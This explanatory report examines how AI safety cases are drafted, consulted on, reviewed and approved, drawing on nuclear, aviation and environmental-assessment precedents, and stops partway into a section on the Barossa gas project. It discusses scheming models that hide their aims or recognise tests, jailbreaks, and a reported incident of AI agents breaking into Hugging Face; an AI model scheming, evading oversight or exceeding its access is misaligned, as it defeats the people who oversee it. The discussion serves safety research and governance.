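# AI safety cases before deployment: drafting, consultation, independent review and approval

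## What is an AI safety case, and which stages does it pass through?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 companies developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun writing them too. The developer usually prepares the case before a major decision such as a public release. Other people may then examine it, and someone with authority over the release decides whether it goes ahead.

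A good safety case does not by itself make anyone safer, because a company could set its launch date first, then write a careful document and file it. It therefore matters whether the work done at each stage between the first draft and the release could change the release.

### Origins

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. At the time, companies in most hazardous industries assured safety by building their plants to specified design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics then argued that following rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system. A safety case requires the company to do that thinking, and reviewers presume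 the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise.

Safety cases have spread widely, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, even though most practitioners believe they do. Safety engineers call the typical failure "paper safety", meaning a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion its writers had already reached.

The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. OpenAI was more tentative. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced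 since July, when its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for an imaginary model.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can send the model requests, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also includes an expiry condition. The developer allows for some improvement in the model after release, from better prompting, better tools or limited further training, and must write a new case once the improvement exceeds that allowance.

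The objectives define "safe enough" in terms a reviewer can check. The sketch requires the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to be below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model anywhere near that precisely. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use broad qualitative objectives instead, or proxies such as a limit on the model's capabilities.

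The arguments are the steps that lead from the evidence to the objectives. In the sketch, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and breaks this down into narrower claims that the model lacks each of the dangerous abilities it would need.

The evidence is whatever supports those steps, such as an evaluation report with the test script attached or a report by outside "red-teamers". These are people the developer asks to attack the model and look for weaknesses.

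A developer can test a model thoroughly and still have no safety case if nobody has written down why those tests would have caught the danger. Researchers at Anthropic, who published outline arguments they called sketches, said a complete safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

### Inability arguments and defeaters

The claim in that sketch, that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, is an inability argument. A developer can also argue that controls around the model would prevent the harm, or that the model would reliably not cause it. Early AI safety cases rely on inability arguments because methods for testing abilities are more developed than methods for testing controls or trustworthiness.

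Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its structure. To cause severe harm (H) by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human (S) and situational awareness (A), which is knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. In symbols:

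H → (S and A)
not (S and A)
therefore not H

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack one of the two premises. A defeater is a specific doubt that breaks a step of the argument unless someone answers it. Barrett and colleagues raised one against the first premise, citing the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The crash required no stealth, only privileged access to many machines and a failure of ordinary checks. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that this was an accident rather than a plot, and that a scheming model could not count on such luck. The example still weakens the premise, which depends on a further claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

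An open defeater, or unresolved doubt, may not be fatal to a safety case if other arguments support the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's and tabulates the doubts against it. One doubt, listed as still open, is that an AI might use strategies with no human analogue, so comparing it with a skilled human could understate the danger. Many of the doubts would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, but the new case relies mostly on control mechanisms and other safeguards, and the paper says there is good reason to drop the inability branch altogether.

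Inability arguments also go out of date because developers make their models more capable. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful to customers. Google DeepMind is therefore working to build abilities that its models must lack for its safety case to hold.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and nine give conditions for halting deployment plans.

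A safety case concerns one system in one setting. Its writers can build on the framework, for instance by arguing that the model stays below every threshold, but Buhl and colleagues hold that the developer must also explain why staying below the thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. If a company has set a threshold wrongly, it can comply with its framework and still release a dangerous model.

A system card is a developer's report about a new model, consisting largely of test results. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews one of Anthropic's in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In one test, researchers gave the model a harmful side task to see whether it could complete it undetected. In another, Anthropic did not draw out the model's full ability, which weakened its confidence in the result. A developer can be this candid about testing in a system card without making a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think such cards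 arguably already contain unstated inability arguments. A reviewer cannot easily find the weak step in an argument that is not written out.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a safety case in function. Under the version of its policy that it adopted in February 2026, the company issues one every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, each report includes threat models, evidence, mitigations, an analysis of the remaining risk and a review of past decisions. Unlike a safety case, a risk report covers the company's risks overall and need not come before any particular release.

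### From draft to deployment

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in three steps. The developer produces the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the reviewed case goes to the decision-makers. Sometimes the same body, such as a regulator, both reviews the case and rules on it. Public consultation, which is familiar from environmental law, and checks after the decision bring the total to five stages.

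| Stage | Who acts | Document that results |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The developer, sometimes with a paid consultant | Draft safety case |
| Public consultation | Members of the public, affected groups, outside experts | Comments and a published reply |
| Independent review | People who did not write the case and do not answer to those who did | Review report |
| Approval | A company body or a regulator | Decision, with or without conditions |
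| Checking after approval | The developer, with outside reviewers or a regulator | Updated safety case, incident reports |

Drafting should begin while the system is still being built, so that developers can change the design if they find a gap in the argument. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI safety cases mostly starts too late, when the model is finished and developers look for reasons to call it safe. They argue that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one of many steps. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly address this complaint by proposing to require safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its performance on tasks.

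The three-step process does not include public consultation. The precedent for it is the environmental impact assessment, a report on a project's likely environmental effects that the public can usually comment on before the project is approved. There are only weak equivalents in AI. OpenAI invited feedback on its training guidelines, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but outsiders were commenting on a general method, not on the case for a particular model.

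Independent reviews vary widely in scale. For the Gemini review, Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, each worked about a day a week for three months, which is roughly four months of one person's work. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo alone is sending six people for four months and plans two public reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they work full time, that is about six times the effort of the Gemini review.

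At the approval stage, regulators in nuclear power and petrochemicals must accept a safety case before they license a plant. In AI, the developer has mostly made the decision. OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before outside release. It also says an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review and oversee these judgements, which leaves open how often they do.

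Developers should keep a safety case up to date after it is approved. Suppose a case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer track the actual share after release and revise the case if it falls, or if someone finds a new jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards).

### When a stage constrains the outcome

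A stage constrains the outcome if a different result at that stage would have changed whether, when or on what conditions the system was deployed. The test is counterfactual, and a stage can be thorough, expensive and public and still fail it. Four questions help to apply it:

1. Does the stage come before the decision?
2. Do the people involved see the evidence?
3. Can they stop the release or attach conditions to it?
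4. Does anyone pay if they are ignored?

The review of the Gemini case does badly on the first two. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as exploratory research. If it was only research, no flaw in it could have delayed deployment. The reviewers also worked largely from published documents, which did not make clear whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or which Google employees would use it.

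OpenAI's guidelines cover the last two stages in more detail. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. However, these managers and leaders all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

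The third question deserves particular weight. If a review finds a share d of the serious faults, and the developer acts on a share h of those findings, the review corrects a share d × h of all the serious faults.

| | Faults found (d) | Findings heeded (h) | Faults corrected (d × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, little authority | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Weaker review, strong authority | 40% | 90% | 36% |

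The less skilled reviewers correct more than four times as many faults. The experts could not close the gap by finding more faults, because even a perfect review would correct only 10% of them if the developer acted on a tenth of its findings. Raising h from 10% to 20% would double the number of faults the experts correct. The calculation probably overstates what a weak review of either kind achieves, because it treats all findings alike, whereas a developer under commercial pressure is likely to fix the easy faults and dispute the ones that would delay a launch.

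Real institutions face a version of this choice. Buhl and colleagues observe that a more independent reviewer, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models than an internal safety team. On these numbers, the board could still be the better safeguard if it has the power to hold a release and the team does not. The calculation doesn't include the safe releases that a body with a veto and poor judgement will also block.

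## What does the developer settle while drafting?

Before an outsider reads a safety case, the developer has decided which harms it covers, how bad a harm must be to count, what the deployment includes, and which tests to run and for how long. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives when a safety case is part of regulation, but that developers can also choose their own. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own. A reviewer who accepts the developer's choices can only check whether the rest of the argument follows from them.

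### Harms, thresholds and scope

Developers make many of these choices in their safety frameworks, before they write a case for any one model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, so a company with careful practices but a sparse document does badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

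Nine of the twelve companies track between two and four kinds of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control over the AI. Most do not explain what they left out, but Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that replicates itself, because it considers the research on them immature. Immature research makes it hard to know how large a risk is, but that is a poor reason to ignore the risk. None of the twelve commits to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list, so a reviewer could check every line of the resulting safety case and still miss a risk the company left out.

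Companies also disagree about what "severe" means. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A biological attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would meet xAI's threshold but probably not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". No company states how probable a severe harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

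The capability thresholds are also mostly defined in words rather than numbers. Developers often use the phrase "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is more exact. It is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

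A developer can also change its thresholds while drafting. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results.

The developer has to settle the scope of the safety case. A narrow deployment, such as one application with vetted users, is easier to defend, but a broad one is worth more to the company. Frontier models have so many uses that nobody can assess every way one might do harm, so the developer has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for instance that a safeguard will resist jailbreaks. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools. Allowing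 for only one month would make the case easier to argue, but the developer would need a new one sooner.

### A worked example

The same sketch requires the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths to be below 10⁻⁷. Suppose a developer tried to show this only by running the system and waiting to see whether such an event happened.

If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−rN). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developer needs a clean record so long that a system with rate r would have produced it no more than 5% of the time:

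e^(−rN) ≤ 0.05
N ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With r = 10⁻⁷, the developer needs about 30 million system-years without a disaster. One disaster-free year shows only that the rate is below about three a year.

Running many copies at once does not help, because the objective covers the whole deployment. A developer who runs a million copies must show that each is a million times safer than a single copy would need to be, which cancels the benefit of the extra copies.

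The developer therefore has to split the risk into parts and estimate each one. Take some invented numbers. Ten groups a year make a serious attempt to use the model for mass murder. Red-teamers have tried 3,000 times to get past the safeguards and failed every time, so by the rule of three an attempt succeeds less than about once in 1,000. That still leaves up to 0.01 successful attempts a year, which is 100,000 times too many. To close the gap, the developer must claim that a group with the model's help has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of going on to kill 1,000 people:

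10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 10⁻⁷

No feasible test could establish the last figure, which rests on somebody's judgement of how hard such attacks are. The ten groups are also a guess, and the 1 in 1,000 holds only if red-teamers attack the way real groups would. A critic who thinks the last figure should be 1 in 100 would put the annual risk at 1 in 10,000, a thousand times over the limit, without disputing any test result. Because the figures are stated, the critic can see which one to dispute. If the objective were something like "no unacceptable risk", the case would still depend on the same judgement, but the critic would find it much harder to locate.

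### Testing time

*OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, a 2025 City AM article based on Financial Times reporting, reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test its new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI responded that it still prioritised safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests on "near final" versions.

In the worked example, if the 3,000 attempts took six months, a team working at the same pace would manage about 115 in a week. Even if every one failed, the developer could claim only that an attempt succeeds less than about once in 38, and the figure that nobody can test would have to be 26 times smaller to meet the same objective. Automated tools can make up for this by running more attempts per day. They help much less with studies of how much a model helps human novices, because those can go only as fast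 as the participants work. If the tests use a near-final version of the model, the developer also has to assume that the last changes made no difference.

A developer that sets its own release date also decides how long its testers get. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 and its agreements with outside evaluators that November could let testing start earlier. Apollo Research's stay inside the company lasts four months, but its staff may have far less time with any one model.

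### Leveson's objection

An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned of this confirmation bias since 2011, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She also fears that a regulator who starts from the developer's argument may adopt the developer's way of thinking instead of acting as an adversary. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites her objection alongside Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers.

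Some safety engineers think the worry is exaggerated. On a professional mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not cripple civil aviation, where the US regulator authorises engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to check designs on its behalf. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that had presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. These are only impressions, though they come from experienced people. If they are right, they show that safety cases are no worse than the alternative, which could be biased too.

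Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that the risk of confirmation bias in safety cases is credible, though they reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an unbiased safety case.

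The point about timing is a fair defence of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, where engineers can start on the argument alongside the design. It doesn't help much in AI, where work on the safety case mostly starts late, as Habli himself complains in the 2026 paper with Feakins and Morgan. Late drafting makes the bias worse, because by then the company has spent its money and wants to release.

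### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan would change

Advocates of AI safety cases usually argue that the method has a long record in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports AI safety cases only if AI developers use those industries' methods. They think work on AI has adopted the name and the basic idea but left out much of the rest.

Established practice is to start with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and assess how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. AI safety cases have mostly started with catastrophes and the capabilities that could cause them. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal other than the one they intended. They ask whether this is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. They also criticise a published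 template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, without an argument that those tests are enough.

They want developers to work through the hazards from the start of development and to keep a log of them. For each one, the developer would first try to remove the hazard, then make the harm less likely or less severe, then record what risk remains and who accepts it. In their example, the hazard is a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction:

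- The developer cannot remove the hazard completely, because the training data is too large to clear of every relevant text.
- It can train the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, but this works imperfectly.
- It can add a further layer, such as training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
- Training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic, so the "risk owner" must decide whether to accept that as the price.

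A reviewer could follow each of these decisions and ask why the developer did not do more. If the case contained only the finished model's scores on weapons tests, the reviewer would have far less to question.

The proposal still leaves the developer a great deal of discretion. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, even a tiny chance of a catastrophe that could kill everyone is an effectively infinite risk, and no company could ever deploy anything. Feakins and colleagues avoid this by using a principle from British safety regulation, under which a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But the company that wants to release the model would weigh those costs itself. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many quantitative methods from older industries will be hard to apply to AI, and their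 safety argument is an illustration, not a case for a real model.

### Faults in real drafts

Two studies of real documents show some of the ways drafts go wrong. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two reviewers separately checked each of the three for faulty reasoning, then agreed on a combined list.

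| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim. Four statements were given as evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three recorded only that someone had specified parts of the training. The argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, but it did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

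In the first case, the two reviewers both flagged only 4 of the 29 faults, although much of the gap arose because reviewer A stopped marking an error that kept recurring. The three cases were chosen for readability and two were preliminary, so we cannot infer from them how common such faults are. Greenwell and colleagues examined only the form of the arguments, so a system with 29 faults in its safety case may still be safe. Even the waste case, which both reviewers found the most convincing, depended on considering only those future human intrusions possible with present-day or moderately improved technology, although the store was meant to last ten million years.

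Environmental assessment gives better evidence on motive because the company proposing a project usually hires the experts who assess it, as The Narwhal reported of British Columbia. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018), by Murray and colleagues, examined ten recent assessments from the province. Assessors hardly ever found that their client's project would have a significant effect. They used a numerical threshold for fewer than 10% of the things they assessed. Whenever a project exceeded a threshold, they called the effect insignificant on the grounds that it was local or temporary, the area was already over the limit, the model was uncertain, or a less strict threshold was more suitable.

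Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2019) report in *Response to critique of “The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment”* that Hegmann's (2019) critique of their study accused them of defaming practitioners, wanting to turn assessment into a science, ignoring its complexity and overlooking the independent check by regulators. A plainer weakness is that the study had no comparison group of assessments by experts whom the developer did not pay, so nobody can say how much of the leniency came from the fee. Still, neutral assessors would probably have judged at least one exceeded threshold to be significant.

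### Whether drafting changes the system

Drafting might also constrain a deployment more than any later stage. An engineer who finds a gap in the argument may add a safeguard, filter the training data or restrict access, and outsiders will never hear about the riskier version. Buhl and colleagues recommend working this way and say that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts. The rarity of significant findings in British Columbia could even be a good sign, if consultants had persuaded companies to move a road or shrink a mine before submitting anything, though that wouldn't explain why projects later exceeded thresholds.

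There is little direct evidence for this view. Buhl and colleagues describe best practice but do not measure its effect. Perhaps the nearest example in AI, cited by Feakins and colleagues, is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training models to reason about safety rules. A lower rate makes a model easier to defend in a safety case, but researchers would have had good reason to do this work even without safety cases. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing the changes they made because a draft safety case failed.

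An author can also close a gap in the argument by changing the claim. Raising a threshold, dropping a harm from the list or assuming less competent attackers is easier than retraining a model. Drafting is therefore more likely to change the system when someone else has set the objectives in advance. Murray and colleagues came to a similar view about environmental assessment, and recommended that governments define the thresholds and make them legally enforceable.

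## Does public consultation change the decision?

Outsiders could object to a developer's objectives before a release if they saw the safety case in time. Frontier AI developers have published a few safety cases and many system cards, but none appears to have posted a draft safety case and answered public comments on it before deciding whether to deploy. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, take public comments on a new reactor design while they are still assessing it. How much the public loses by not being consulted on AI depends on whether comments change decisions in the fields that invite them.

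### Comments on AI guidelines and rules

OpenAI invited comments on its training guidelines, which describe a general method. The Indian Express reported that, under one guideline, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a model that does. An outside researcher could still usefully argue for a stricter threshold, though OpenAI is free to ignore the replies.

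The EU held a far larger consultation, though it too concerned general rules. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them, including by sending regulators a safety report on the riskiest models. The European Commission began drafting the code on 30 September 2024 and aimed to finish by May 2025. Thirteen experts led four working groups through successive drafts, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. According to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including academics, developers, safety experts, civil society groups and EU government representatives.

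Developers had more access to the consultation than other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Developers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Some 350 other organisations could not attend these, and sources said they never received the minutes. In the large meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one separate workshop, after the third draft, at which the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

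Google complained of the opposite problem, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. By headcount it was right, since developers made up fewer than one in ten of the organisations. The headcount is a poor guide to influence, though, as the changes between the second and third drafts suggest:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must assess the risk | Developers need consider it only in some circumstances |
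| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | A ban | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, in identical words. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated and that the drafters gave them what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the request caused the change. The drafters might have softened the text even without hearing from Google. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, had warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the EU commissioner responsible had promised that the Code would create no "extra burden".

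The third draft did not satisfy the companies either. US diplomats sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). Publishers and other rights-holders, whose interests opposed the companies', also objected, and Spain called for a comprehensive revision. The EU's AI Office, which ran the process, moved the deadline to August to allow more feedback, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The late objections may have had some effect. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said in a statement to IAPP, reported in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text and that developers had "obtained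 important concessions".

Developers could threaten not to sign the EU AI Code of Practice. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some officials treated big companies' signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which let companies dilute it by refusing to sign. They also say that a few US companies got exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They think the Commission made unnecessary concessions, because it could have adopted the Code without the signatures and made it the official standard for everyone.

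Both pieces come from critics of the companies, but more detached observers agree with part of the account. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many people to follow.

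The Commission's choice of consultants to help run the consultation also caused a dispute. It had hired a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose work, according to insiders, included reviewing or summarising the written comments. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud, and the Centre's paying members included the largest technology companies. Campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the consortium slanted a summary, but anyone who summarises hundreds of submissions decides which points the drafters will read.

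### Comments on US impact statements

US federal agencies have taken comments on environmental impact statements for half a century under the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies when an agency builds, funds or permits a project. If the likely effects are serious, the agency first asks the public what it should study, a stage called scoping. It then publishes a draft statement and typically takes comments for 45 days. The agency must respond to substantive comments when it publishes the final statement. It announces its decision after a further wait, usually 30 days.

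In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) tested whether comments on a draft impact statement change the final version. They found 47 water and energy projects in California with a final statement from 2012 to 2017, and could get the draft, the comments and the final version for 27 of them. The median length was 475 pages for the drafts and 520 for the final versions. The researchers trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven subjects: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, climate change, aesthetics, and social and cultural effects. They then measured how much of the classified text each subject took up. If agencies were working the comments into their analysis, the subjects that the public cared about should have taken up a larger share of the final version than of the draft.

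Public comments often had a different emphasis from the draft, but the final statement kept the draft's emphasis almost exactly. The researchers could not distinguish the average change from zero for any of the seven subjects. Agencies did reply to the comments, but mostly in an appendix, which the researchers left out when they measured the main text.

Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. An agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered fish without changing the word count, and the software would not detect it. The researchers read only some of the statements themselves, and saw no substantial reversals in those.

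The method would also struggle to detect small additions. The software assigned a subject to about 36% of the sentences, or roughly 238 pages of an average 660-page final statement. If water takes up a fifth of those pages and a comment prompts the agency to add five more about a polluted aquifer, water's share rises from 20% to less than 22%. Those five pages could matter a great deal to people who drink from the aquifer, but with only 27 projects, a shift of that size in a few of them could easily go unnoticed.

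Timing could also explain the result. People who spoke up during scoping may have influenced the draft, so comparing the draft with the final version misses their effect. Consultants who have written these statements for years may also anticipate the usual complaints. This would be a real effect of consultation, but the study can't show that it happened. The researchers noticed that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives during scoping but were seriously considering only one or two by the draft. Someone who first hears of a project when the draft comes out is therefore often commenting after the agency has ruled out most of the alternatives.

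Comparing documents cannot show whether the project changed. Ulibarri and colleagues cite only one earlier study of how impact statements affect regulators' decisions. Hansen and colleagues (2013) found that the statement itself had little influence, but that the working group formed to prepare it did influence the decisions. If that holds more widely, people who want to change a project will achieve more by joining the group that writes the statement than by commenting on the finished draft.

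### Whose comments count

Eckerd (2014), as summarised by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that agencies gave only minimal acknowledgement to more than half of the comments on impact statements, and to up to 80% at some agencies. Organised groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive response. This could be because agencies are biased or because organised groups send better evidence.

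US agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it before issuing the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined whether those comments changed the rules. It covered more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them, and recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and which way the final rule had moved from the proposal. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, and businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. Agencies did not appear to move towards what other groups had asked for.

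Comments can change a government decision even after officials have published a draft. The study doesn't prove that agencies defer to business as such, because businesses may have known more about what compliance would cost, or may have asked for changes the agency was already inclined to make. The rules were also mostly low-profile, and the politics of a famous rule might work differently. Still, the pattern resembles the drafting of the EU Code, where developers were few but got much of what they asked for. In an open consultation on an AI safety case, most of the detailed comments could easily come from AI companies and their customers.

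### Why US courts enforce the procedure and not the result

Commenters ignored by a US agency can sue, but the remedy is limited. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in a national forest in Washington state argued that the Forest Service could not issue a permit without a complete plan for reducing the damage. The state's game department feared that development could halve the valley's mule deer herd, while the Forest Service expected a loss of about 15%. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Forest Service, writing that the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under the Act, the agency could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, so long as it had first studied and disclosed the effects.

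Opponents could still use the procedure to cause delay. If a court found the environmental impact statement inadequate, it could set aside the approval and make the agency redo the work, so agencies had a reason to consider serious comments carefully. The Supreme Court weakened that incentive in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). An appeals court had struck down the approval of a railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, because the regulator had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail, and that the regulator did not have to assess drilling and refining projects separate from the railway.

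The Court added that a judge need not overturn an approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to believe that a better one might have led the agency to reject the project. This is close to the counterfactual test for whether a stage constrains the outcome, but here it works against the commenters. Someone who finds a real gap in the analysis may now also have to persuade a judge that filling it could have changed the agency's mind. That will be hard if the procedure rarely changes minds, as the California study suggests. Agencies less afraid of lawsuits may write shorter statements (the one for the railway ran to about 3,600 pages) and give more attention to the few comments that matter, but it is too early to know.

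### The Barossa gas project

Australian law gave a small group of people power over Barossa, a large offshore gas project north of the Tiwi Islands, which lie off Darwin. The energy company Santos committed about US$3.6 billion to the project in March 2021. Before it could drill, Santos needed the national offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, to accept an environment plan. NOPSEMA could do so only if it was reasonably satisfied that Santos had consulted everyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect.

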